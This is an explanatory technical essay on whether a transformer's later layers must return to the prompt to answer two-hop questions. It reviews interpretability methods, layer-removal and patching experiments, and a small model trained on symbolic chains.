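# Multi-hop tasks in which a language model's later layers must return to the context

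## How a language model reads its prompt, layer by layer

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the prompt through a fixed stack of layers. A multi-hop task is a question whose answer takes several lookups, or hops, each of which depends on the result of the one before. One of the smallest examples is "Ann's boss is Bea. Bea's boss is Cy. Ann's boss's boss is". The first hop goes from Ann to Bea, and the second goes from Bea to Cy. Bea is called the bridge entity because she links the two hops.

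These tasks have become test cases in the debate over what the later layers of a transformer do. Several experiments suggest early aggregation, meaning that the model gathers what it needs from the prompt in the early and middle layers and reads little from it after that. A two-hop question looks like a counterexample. Nothing singles out the second sentence as the one to read until some layer has arrived at Bea, so it seems that a later layer has to go back to the prompt and use Bea to find that sentence, which we call late rereading. Whether the model has to do this depends on a few facts about how transformers work.

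### Tokens, layers and attention

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at every position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

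$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention sublayer and $m$ from its MLP sublayer, a small network that works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The layers have no other channel between them, and whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position (the closing "is" in the example) into a probability for every possible next token.

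Only attention moves information from one position to another. Each position computes three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes the values in proportion to those weights and adds the result at the position the query came from. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, in units called attention heads. For one head the weights are

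$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $M$ is a mask. The mask is minus infinity for every position that comes later in the text, so a token can attend only to itself and to what precedes it. For the example this means that the vectors at "Bea" and "Cy" come out the same whatever question follows. The question can't change how the model processes the facts, only what the final position takes from them.

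The queries, keys and values of layer $n$ all come from the vectors that layer $n-1$ outputs. A token at layer $n$ can therefore read only what other tokens had computed by layer $n-1$. Suppose a model has 32 layers and "Bea" first appears at the final position in layer 20. Only layers 21 to 32 can use it to find Cy, even if the layer best suited to that lookup is among the first 20, which have already run.

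The number of layers doesn't grow with the difficulty of the question. The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers, and the models studied in *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) have 32 to 80. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) showed how a fixed depth can limit a model. They trained small models to execute programs of 100 statements that set, raise and lower variables. Each update leaves the variable's current value one layer higher, until there are no layers left. A four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy with three variables, and doubling its layers raised that only to 47.4%. A redesigned network, in which every layer can read a summary of everything computed at earlier tokens, reached 99.1%.

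All this concerns a single forward pass, one run through the layers, which produces one token. If the model writes "Bea" in its output, the word enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. Researchers who want to know what the layers do without this help therefore ask for the answer as the very next token. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) does this with its family stories.

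### Two routes to Cy

Here is the obvious way to answer the question about Ann, stripped to the fewest layers.

- In layer 1, each name picks up its neighbour: the first "Bea" acquires a mark meaning "boss of Ann", "Cy" acquires one meaning "boss of Bea", and the final position collects "Ann" and "boss's boss".
- In layer 2, the final position's query matches the mark "boss of Ann" and brings back Bea.
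- In layer 3, the new query, built from Bea, matches the mark "boss of Bea" and brings back Cy.

The final position has gone to the prompt twice, and the first trip determined where the second one went.

The other way starts with the same layer 1. In layer 2, the token "Cy" already carries a mark of Bea, so its query can match the earlier "Bea" and pick up the link to Ann. "Cy" now carries the mark "boss's boss of Ann", and in layer 3 the final position finds it with a single lookup, without Bea ever appearing there.

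Both routes take three layers on this count, and in the third the final position attends to "Cy". Real models probably spread each step over several layers. The first route directs that last lookup by changing the query at the final position, and the second by changing the key at "Cy". Elhage and colleagues similarly distinguish attention heads that build on earlier heads through their queries from those that do so through their keys.

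On the second route, the model has to store the link to Ann at the token "Cy" without any information from the question, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens. In a prompt with forty employees, it would have to store a link at every name, whether or not the question needs it. This requires no extra layers, since the model processes all positions in parallel, but it does take up room in the vectors.

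Sentence order matters less than it may seem. If the prompt reads "Bea's boss is Cy. Ann's boss is Bea.", the position of "Cy" can't receive information about Ann, because Ann appears later. But the second "Bea" can first retrieve Cy from the earlier sentence, so when the final position attends to that "Bea", it receives Cy as well. Elhage and colleagues would class this as composition through the value, because the earlier step changes what information is moved, not where attention goes.

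### Attending, depending, needing

Claims that late layers do or don't "use" the context tend to run three questions together.

Attention weights show whether late layers attend to the context, but this is of little use on its own. Each head's weights always add up to one, so every head in every layer attends to something. Elhage and colleagues also stress that where a head attends is separable from what information it moves, so a head can put most of its weight on "Cy" and copy nothing that affects the answer.

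To test whether the answer causally depends on that attention, one has to cut the connection and see whether the model still answers "Cy". *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024), a study of how models combine supplied text with stored knowledge, measures the attention weights towards the subject of a question and then cuts those connections.

Whether every correct solution requires the final position to find Bea first and then return to the context depends on the task and the architecture. No experiment on one trained model can settle this, since another model might solve the task differently. A worked-out solution that avoids this sequence is enough to show that it isn't necessary, and the route through the token "Cy" is such a solution.

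A model can have late attention without its answer depending on it. Even if the answer does depend on late attention, the task may not require it, because the model may have learned one of several methods that work. If every correct solution did require late attention, a model without it would have to fail or guess. A model may also need to read the prompt again after finding Bea without needing to do so in the last third of the stack. In a 32-layer model, both lookups could be finished by layer 10, even if the second has to come after the first.

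### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

In the running example, the prompt contains both facts, and "Bea" and "Cy" are evidence tokens, meaning tokens that carry a fact on which the answer depends. By contrast, the query that Biran and colleagues use as their illustration, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", mentions neither John Lennon nor Yoko Ono. The model has to supply both from its weights, the numbers fixed during training that stay the same for every prompt.

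A two-hop failure means something different in each case. With Ann and Bea, the facts remain available at their positions in every layer, provided the residual stream there has kept them in a usable form, and success depends on whether a late layer fetches them. With Lennon, the prompt may not contain the second fact, so if a late layer has only just identified the bridge entity, the fact must be in the weights of the layers that follow. A prompt can also mix the two cases by stating that Ann's favourite singer is John Lennon and then asking for the singer's spouse. Invented people are better for testing whether a model reads the prompt, because it may answer questions about famous people from memory.

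A fact stored in a language model's weights can reach the answer through a token in the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied one-hop sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer, Apple, comes from the weights. They found that early MLP sublayers add facts about the company to the representation of the last token of "Beats Music", and that attention in the upper layers then extracts the right one, in about 70% of predictions. Attention from an upper layer to the prompt therefore doesn't prove that the prompt stated the fact.

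### Looking inside a running model

Most of the evidence comes from five techniques. Each works on hidden states (the vectors at each position after each layer) or on the attention between positions.

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the stack, as if the computation stopped there. In the running example, it might show "Bea" at the final position in layer 15 and "Cy" in layer 25, which would fit the route through Bea. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that the lens is correlational and doesn't test whether the model goes on to use the word displayed. If a word doesn't appear, that is also weak evidence that the model hasn't represented it, because middle layers may encode things in a format that the output layer can't decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with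 the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that has the model describe a hidden state in words. The state is copied into a different prompt, such as a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder, and the model continues from there. This often works in early layers where the logit lens shows nothing. However, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the layers that run after the copying can add information. This matters most for stored facts, because a state that holds only "the performer of Imagine" might become "John Lennon" during the description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1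 8B on six sets of simple facts. The model averaged 64% when given only the original text and the question, with no hidden state, against 38% with Patchscopes. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of what the hidden states contain. The problem is smaller for Ann and Bea, because the model can't see the original prompt while describing the state and has no stored knowledge of who Ann's boss is.

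Attention knockout sets the mask to minus infinity between chosen positions in chosen layers, so that no information passes directly between them there. If the model stops answering "Cy" when the final position can't attend to the facts in layers above 20, the answer depended on that attention. But information can also reach the final position indirectly, through other positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocks several layers at once to prevent this, and in the running example one would also have to cut off "Ann's" and "boss's" in the question, which could carry information from the facts to the final position. Blocking attention also disturbs the computation, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose among named options, blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as a control.

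Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose the final position's state at layer 20 is copied from a run in which Bea's boss is Di into the run in which her boss is Cy. If the answer changes to "Di", the final position already held the result of the second hop by layer 20. If it stays "Cy", some later layer must have fetched Cy from the prompt, because the copied state came from a run that never mentioned Cy. That later fetch might only have repeated an earlier one, so the test shows that the model rereads the prompt but doesn't show that it needs to.

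A component may matter even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when an answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone in a corrupted run changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, is therefore too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere. The direction of patching also matters. Copying a state from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Backup components complicate the test of necessity because they can take over when a patch disables the usual one. Any finding also holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching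 in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can change the conclusion.

Back-patching, from Biran and colleagues, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and reruns the layers above it. If "Bea" reached the final position at layer 20, moving that state to layer 5 gives the model fifteen more layers to find Cy. If this corrects a wrong answer, it suggests that the intermediate result was present but arrived too late. The usual criterion is generous. Biran and colleagues count a success if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. They also say that back-patching isn't a practical way to run a model, since nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. A corrected answer also doesn't show whether the extra layers read the prompt again or retrieved a fact stored in the lower layers' weights.

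## Experiments suggesting that late layers hardly need the context

In its strongest form, the early-aggregation claim is that a language model no longer needs the rest of its prompt after about the middle layer. The final position would by then hold everything needed for the answer, and the remaining layers would work on that one vector, so erasing the rest of the prompt would not change the answer. For the question about Ann in a 32-layer model, the final position would have to hold Cy, or enough to work out Cy, by about layer 16.

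### Wiping out the prompt partway up

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) ran a model normally up to some layer $k$, replaced the hidden states of all tokens except the current one with random vectors, and then ran the remaining layers. If the model still gives the same answer, the layers above $k$ can't have needed anything that the earlier tokens held. They used three 32-layer models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) for the text tasks. Because these models did very poorly at arithmetic, they used a fourth for it, Llemma-7B, which has extra training in mathematics.

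| Task | Number of items | Where random states stopped hurting |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 194 | about the top 30% of layers, in all three models |
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 1,000 | from layers 25–27 in Llama2-7B; never completely in Mistral-7B and Yi-6B |
| Summaries of news articles | 100 | the top layers in Yi-6B; Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B scored substantially lower |
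| Sums of two or three single digits | 1,320 | about the top 10% of layers, in Llemma-7B |

The results on the capitals task fit the claim best. Random states in the lower layers brought the models down to chance, and in almost every case there was one layer after which performance suddenly improved. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. This changed the models' answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in the lower layers but made no difference in the top third.

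The results on the other tasks are much less clear. On SQuAD, the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Yi-6B rose sharply from chance when the noise started between layers 15 and 23, but it never fully recovered. Llemma's accuracy on the sums rose gradually.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz got the more impressive figure, that half the layers can do without the prompt, from a gentler intervention. They froze the earlier tokens, so that every layer above $k$ received those tokens' states from layer $k$. With the top half frozen, all three models did as well as usual on the capitals, and so did Llemma on the sums. But freezing doesn't stop late layers from reading the prompt. If the facts about Ann and Bea are in place at layer 16, the final position can still retrieve Bea in layer 18 and Cy in layer 22. Freezing does show that the prompt's tokens need no further processing, which would rule out the route through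 the token "Cy" if that route needed the upper layers.

On the sums, freezing did no harm from layer 16 onward, while random states did harm almost up to the top layer. One would expect this pattern if the digits were ready by layer 16 and the final position kept reading them for most of the remaining layers. But the pattern could also arise because attention to random vectors adds noise at the final position, which some tasks may tolerate less than others.

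A last experiment removed the attention sublayers above layer $k$. This hurt performance on the text tasks about as much as the noise did, but on the sums it left Llemma at chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention in every layer. That can't fully explain the result, because random states in the last few layers did no harm. In those layers, at least, removing attention probably disrupted something other than how the model reads the digits.

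None of the four tasks forces a model to return to the prompt with something it has just worked out. A question about a capital needs one lookup, and the capital itself comes from the weights. In SQuAD, one sentence of the paragraph contains the answer. A summary draws on many parts of an article but doesn't require a chain of lookups. Only the three-term sums, such as 1+2+3, have an intermediate result, and the model doesn't need the result of 1+2 to find the 3. It can collect all three digits at once and add them afterwards. Llemma also got only about half of the three-term sums right even without interference, compared with about 80% of the two-term sums.

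### Sums that need one trip

Later work on arithmetic gives clearer results. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) had the 32-layer Llama-3-8B add numbers of up to three digits and answer with a single token. Removing attention from layers 18 to 32 preserved at least 99.9% of the model's correct answers. Removing it from layer 17 as well reduced accuracy to about zero. Activation patching, in which Yan copied the final-position state from one sum into the model's run on another, gave the same boundary. The model never gave the first sum's answer when the state was copied at layer 16 or earlier, and always did when it was copied at layer 17 or later.

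Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, went further and tested how little reading the same model needs to add three numbers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same place, so no token carried any information about the other numbers. For the next two layers, the final position could attend to everything. After that, every token could attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text. With these restrictions, the model kept 99.5% of the answers that the full model got right. The second of the two reading layers, the 17th, is also where Yan found that reading stops.

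Mamidanna and colleagues call this a two-hop task and say their result contradicts Biran and colleagues, who found that the second hop happens in later layers than the first. I think the evidence points to a different kind of task rather than a contradiction.

The stripped-down model has a separate attention head for each of the three numbers, and it can fetch them in parallel because their positions in the prompt are known from the start. No similar method works for Cy, whose sentence matters only because of Bea.

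The two-layer result also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, needed seven or eight reading layers for arithmetic on two numbers, and even then kept only 44% to 79% of their correct answers, depending on the operation. Wording had an even larger effect. Llama-3-8B kept all its correct answers when the prompt began "The sum of", but almost none when the same addition was written as a story about John's and Jane's cookies (0.5%) or as a short Python program that stores the numbers in variables (0.1%). The full model gets more than 99% of both right.

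The Python version needs an extra lookup, from a variable's name to its value. The stripped-down model could have failed because its late layers couldn't read from the context, or because its tokens couldn't exchange information in the first 15 layers, where a variable's name might normally pick up its value. Either way, a finding about bare sums doesn't carry over to the same sums in a sentence.

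### What the second half of the layers does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured what individual layers contribute, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They also checked other Llama and Qwen models. They first compared the size of what each layer adds to the residual stream with the size of what is already there. This ratio drops sharply around the middle layers, most of all for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers.

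Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the layers above it did and had hardly any effect on later tokens, but it changed the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that the second half refines the prediction of the next token and computes little that the model can reuse at later tokens.

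This is compatible with late rereading, for the same reason that freezing is. At layer 60, the final position can still read what layer 10 wrote at the token "Cy", because skipping layer 50 at "Cy" doesn't change it.

Another of their tests does bear on late reading. They replaced the state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle layers and hardly at all after that, and the numbers for later steps stopped mattering no later than the others. In a two-hop example the pattern was less clear, but replacing states in the second half of the layers again had little effect. This is probably the paper's best evidence for early aggregation on a multi-hop question, though it comes from individual prompts.

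For a more systematic test they defined a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\, e_l}{\sum_{l} e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance, so it should rise if questions with more hops use later layers. On 20 questions for each number of hops from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, it didn't. Nor did it rise with the difficulty of competition problems.

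The score measures only effects on later tokens, so it would miss cases where the final position's late layers read information from earlier in the context. MQuAKE's questions are also about real people and places, so a model may answer them from memory.

Csordás and colleagues also report an exception, Qwen 3 32B, which seems to start combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, where a single layer moves most of it. Small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps. Reading the context at a fixed depth therefore looks like something large models learn in training rather than a limit of the architecture.

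Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. Effective depth is meant to be the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They measured it in three ways: where a layer's output begins to reinforce the residual stream instead of erasing parts of it, where the logit lens gets reasonably close to the final prediction, and where the top five words of the two begin to overlap. Effective depth stayed roughly constant as a share of the model's total depth, from everyday text completion to school mathematics to competition problems. It was also no different in versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

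However, the three measures put this layer in very different places. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, they give layers 20, 25 and 26. For one small model, the second measure gives layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition problems, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable. If the prediction settles only at layer 25 of 28, the model could still read the prompt in fairly late layers before that. None of the three measures tests whether a layer reads the prompt.

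Harder problems may also be a poor test of whether a model uses more layers when a task requires them. A competition problem is hard largely because its solution has many steps, and a model that writes the steps out can spread them over hundreds of forward passes. Each word of the solution might need no more layers than a word in the solution to an easy problem. Curth and colleagues use family stories to vary the number of hops within a single pass, and they partly disagree with both papers.

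### Late layers that copy a name

The most direct challenge to the strong claim comes from a single-hop task. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base on prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. If the early-aggregation account is right, the final position should contain information about "Einstein" by the middle layers.

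He and colleagues gave the model access to the name in only 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The success rate was zero for every window in the first half of the layers. Windows in the second half worked, and the best of them came close to full recovery. Two groups of layers did most of the copying, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while layers around 24 did less. In a separate test, they blocked attention to the name in eight layers at a time. Blocking in the first half caused few or no failures, and blocking either of the two late groups caused the most.

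The paper calls the two groups necessary and sufficient, which is a little strong, since a necessary group can't be replaced by the other one, and a 12-layer window at the end did very well without layer 20. The window test also excluded prompts on which the model failed when the surrounding words could no longer attend to the name. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a model that has taken everything it needs from the context by layer 18.

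The early layers contribute something. When none of the other words in the prompt could attend to the name, the model often produced a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often failed entirely. For example, when asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" is a person's name, it answered "Mouse". Letting the other words attend to the name in just two layers fixed much of this, and layers 5 and 6 worked best.

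Those words don't seem to store the name. When the final position could attend to them but not to the name, the model nearly always failed. In the two worst formats, they mainly affected where the final position attended. Without them, late attention to the name fell sharply, and when He and colleagues restored that attention directly, almost all the answers were correct again. So early layers help determine which token the late layers read. Work on stories about characters' beliefs has also found that particular layers retrieve a value.

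This may explain some of the inconsistency in the earlier results. On SQuAD, where a model has to copy words from a paragraph, two of three models never fully recovered from noise in late layers. A model can name a capital without copying it from the context. Differences between model families could also matter, since Csordás and colleagues found that Qwen models use more of their layers than Llama models do.

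### What averages can hide

If one question in twenty on a benchmark requires a model's later layers to return to the prompt, an average score can make the effect of removing the prompt halfway through the layers look small. Even if the model then failed all of those questions, its score would drop by at most five percentage points as a result.

Csordás and colleagues partly guard against this by recording the largest effect across their prompts, because late layers might matter only rarely. But a random sample of ten problems is small. If 5% of problems are of the relevant kind, such a sample has about a 60% chance of containing none.

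The scoring method can also hide a model's dependence on its deeper layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from two 8B models and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when the researchers just compared the probabilities of the given options, but removing middle or deeper layers also lowered scores substantially when the models had to write an answer.

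The results also depend on the task. Llama-3.1-8B could still look up a value by its key almost perfectly when any one of its later layers was removed. But on GSM8K, removing certain single attention heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Since the model writes out its working on GSM8K, those heads may be attending to its own earlier steps rather than the question, so this isn't yet evidence that late layers return to the prompt.

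### What would count as a counterexample

A convincing counterexample needs a prompt that states both facts about invented people and includes distractor chains of the same form, so that only the link through Bea identifies Cy as the answer. The model has to answer correctly with its next word. Blocking the final position and the rest of the question from attending to "Bea's boss is Cy" in the late layers should then reduce accuracy to that of guessing among the names, while blocking a distractor sentence should have little effect.

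The results on copying show that this isn't enough, because a model might determine early that "Cy" is the token to read and only retrieve it late, as it does with "Einstein". The experimenter also has to show that what the model reads late depends on the intermediate result. If the prompt also gives the boss of someone called Dee, for example, replacing Bea with Dee in the final position's state at some layer should make the model retrieve the name of Dee's boss.

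The layer at which a swap redirects the answer matters because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz claim that a model can do without the prompt in the final 30% to 50% of its layers. In a 32-layer model, a swap that works at layer 10 is consistent with their claim. One that works at layer 18 contradicts the 50% version, and one that works at layer 25 contradicts the 30% version too. If no swap works after the middle layer on questions that the model gets right, then early aggregation extends to multi-hop questions, perhaps because the model takes the route through the token "Cy".

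## Two linked facts among distractors in the prompt

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts close to the counterexample described above. Each prompt states both facts of a two-hop chain among distractor chains of the same form. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly on these prompts, and some did no better than guessing among the chains. Guo and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer on an abstract version of the task. It also guessed at first, but it learned to answer almost perfectly, and it is small enough for researchers to trace how it does so.

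### A task made of symbols

Each sequence contains five two-hop chains, written in symbols from a vocabulary of 30. A chain from A to B to C takes up four tokens, "A B" and "B C". Five chains fill 20 tokens, and the start marker, the query and the answer bring the total to 23. The query repeats the first symbol of one chain, and the correct answer is the last symbol of that chain.

No symbol belongs to two chains. The chains can interleave, so other pairs may stand between "A B" and "B C", but the first fact of a chain always comes before the second. Guo and colleagues reassign the symbols at random for every sequence, so memorising that B leads to C does not help the model. In the next sequence, B may lead to a different symbol or not appear at all.

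The left symbol of each pair is called the parent and the right symbol the child. B occurs twice, once as the child of A and once as the parent of C. Since nothing separates the pairs, parents and children alternate after the start marker, and a token's position alone determines its role, which isn't true in ordinary sentences.

The model has one attention head in each of its three layers. Guo and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps, with 512 new sequences at each step. Skipping all the MLP sublayers barely changed its accuracy at any stage of training, so the model relies on its three attention operations to do the task.

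### How the model guesses

After about 400 steps, the model gives the end of the right chain roughly the same probability as it gives, on average, to the ends of the other four chains. Guessing at random among the five ends would be right 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing among all 30 symbols. At this stage, the model has learned what kind of symbol can be an answer but not how to find the right one.

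Even this takes some work, because B and C are both children and any symbol can play either part. However, only B also appears as a parent, and the model uses this difference in its second and third layers. Suppose the prompt has only two chains, "A B B C D E E F", followed by the query "A". In layer 2, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and stores a mixture of them. In layer 3, the final position attends equally to all the children. Each child's contribution raises that child's score and lowers the scores of the parents it has stored.

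| Child | Symbol whose score it raises | Symbols whose scores it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | A |
| C | C | A, B |
| E | E | A, B, D |
| F | F | A, B, D, E |

B and E each gain once as children but lose at least once as parents, which cancels the gain. Nothing lowers C or F, the ends of the two chains, and they tie. They would also tie if the query were "D", because no step of the calculation compares the query with the chains.

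In the trained model the cancellation is rougher. Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the end tokens' contribution in layer 3. At step 400, an end token raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the score of an earlier bridge by only 1.55. A bridge near the end of the prompt, with few children after it, probably keeps some of its probability. The scores of bridges after the end token hardly changed (−0.02), which shows that the model computes the suppression from the sequence it is given and hasn't memorised it for particular symbols.

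Here, the final position attends equally to every child in the prompt in the last layer. This isn't late rereading, because nothing the earlier layers computed about the query affects where the final position attends.

### How the model finds the right answer

By step 10,000, the same three layers handle the prompt differently.

- In layer 1, each child attends to its parent, the token just before it, and copies it. The first B now also carries A, C carries B, E carries D, and F carries E.
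- In layer 2, the final position holds A, and its query matches the child that carries A. That is the first B, so the final position copies B.
- In layer 3, the final position uses B as its query, which matches the child that carries B. That is C, and C becomes the answer.

Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query mechanism. It makes one hop per layer once the copying is done, so a chain of $k$ hops takes $k+1$ layers.

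For Ann and her boss's boss, this would be the route through Bea. In the last step, the final position attends to the prompt again using B, which it didn't have until layer 2 had run. Before that, it held only A, which matches nothing stored at C. If the query had been "D", layer 2 would have retrieved E, and layer 3 would have attended to F. So late rereading, meaning attention directed by an intermediate result, occurs in at least one trained transformer.

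The evidence for this comes mainly from attention maps. They would be weak support in a large model, but they are more convincing here because each layer has a single head and the MLPs contribute almost nothing. The chains also change places from one sequence to the next, so the last head needs some earlier result to find C. The layer 2 map indicates that this result is B, because the final position attends only to the correct bridge. Guo and colleagues also checked that the vectors a head passes on point in different directions from the ordinary vectors for the same symbols, which lets one position hold its own symbol and a copied one without mixing them up. The evidence would be stronger if replacing B with E at the final position just before layer 3 changed the answer from C to F.

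The task doesn't require this method. Pointer doubling, the counterpart of the route through the token "Cy", would also fit into three layers, but the model didn't learn it.

In a three-layer model, the last layer is also the earliest one in which the second hop can happen, so the result is weak evidence of how late a deeper model would read the context.

### From guessing to looking up

The model switches between the two methods suddenly. It improves slowly over about the first 400 steps, as it learns to guess. At around step 800 its accuracy rises sharply, and it soon gets nearly everything right. Small transformers trained on variable assignments in short programs also go through distinct phases.

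Some of the mechanism for guessing remains after the change. By step 2,000, an end token lowered the score of an earlier bridge by 4.80, about three times as much as at step 400, and raised its own score by 11.50. This may still be useful because the final position holds B, a plausible wrong answer, after layer 2, and the contribution from C lowers B's score.

The paper is less clear about when the copying in layer 1 begins. The main text describes it as common to both methods, but the appendix describes attention maps from step 400 in which layer 1 attends evenly to all earlier tokens. Guessing doesn't require the copies, since in layer 2 the children can attend to the parents by position. The copying therefore probably forms later, together with the two lookups that depend on it.

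Guo and colleagues tested their explanation of the sudden change with a much simpler model that has just three adjustable numbers. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the copying in layer 1, $\beta$ that of the lookup in layer 2, and $\gamma$ that of the lookup in layer 3. In place of a full softmax they use

$$\tilde S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

which is the attention that one token receives if its score is $u$ and $M$ other tokens all have a score of zero. They also assume that the vectors for different symbols are perpendicular and have length one. With that assumption, their equations reduce to

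$$w_1 = \tilde S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = \tilde S(\beta\, w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = \tilde S(\gamma\, w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

$$\text{Loss} = -\log \tilde S(\xi\, w_3, V)$$

Here $w_1$ is the attention from a child to its parent, $w_2$ is the attention from the final position to the first B, and $w_3$ is the attention from the final position to C after that. $N$ and $2N$ are the numbers of competing positions, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\xi$, fixed at 30, is how strongly reading C favours C as the answer. When $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are all very large, the loss is almost zero. When they are all zero, the loss is close to that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

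The products in these equations explain why learning stalls at first. If $N = 10$ and every parameter starts at zero, $w_1$ is 1/11 and $w_2$ is 1/21, so the equation for $w_3$ multiplies $\gamma$ by 1/231. Raising $\gamma$ then has almost no effect, so gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in proportion to how much the change reduces the loss, hardly changes $\gamma$. But each small increase in $w_1$ or $w_2$ makes $\gamma$ matter more, and vice versa, until all three increase rapidly together.

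That is what happened in the simulation. The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped as all three parameters jumped together. The simulation did not show the slow early improvement seen in the transformer. Guo and colleagues conclude that learning to guess causes the slow phase and learning the sequential query causes the abrupt one.

The simulation supports this only in part. It shows that three interlocking pieces are enough to produce a sudden drop. But the simplified model could learn only the sequential query, so its success is little help in ruling out other causes of the drop in the transformer. Pointer doubling also has steps that depend on one another and would probably give a similar curve. Because the simplified model had only one method available, the simulation also can't explain why the transformer learned one method and not the other, although the paper's introduction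 presents it as a way to study this. The similar timing of the two jumps (step 800 and step 1,000) means little, since the two models used different training algorithms and learning rates.

It would be more convincing to intervene on the transformer itself, for example by holding the attention in layer 2 at its step-400 pattern for the rest of training and checking whether the jump still happens.

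### One distractor halves the score

For the large models, Guo and colleagues wrote six templates about grandmothers, grandfathers, places, languages, species and time zones. In the species template, the first sentence places species A in genus B, the second places genus B in family C, and the prompt ends where the name of A's family should come next. They filled the templates with common first names for people and invented names, such as "Zorvath" and "Glacidae", for places and species. As in the symbol task, the first fact of a chain always came before the second. They measured the probability that the model gave to the first token of the right answer.

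Guo and colleagues ran their main test on Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning. With one chain in the prompt, the model usually answered correctly. Adding one distractor chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half on every topic. With more distractors, that probability fell further and stayed close to the average probability of the end of each distractor chain. They infer that Llama 2 guesses as their small model does early in training, and that it has stopped just short of the abrupt change.

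These results are poor evidence that Llama 2 guesses by cancelling out the bridges, though it may well be guessing. The sentences offer much easier ways to pick out the possible answers. The answer to a question about a family must be C or F, because only those two names follow "the family". In the template about languages, the ends are the only languages in the prompt. Cancellation would be most useful in the template about grandparents, where both facts use the same relation.

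The guessing may not be random either. The published figures are averages over many prompts, with the chains in random order. A model that always chose the chain that finishes last would be confidently right on half of the two-chain prompts and confidently wrong on the rest, and its average would look the same as if it had split its probability evenly every time.

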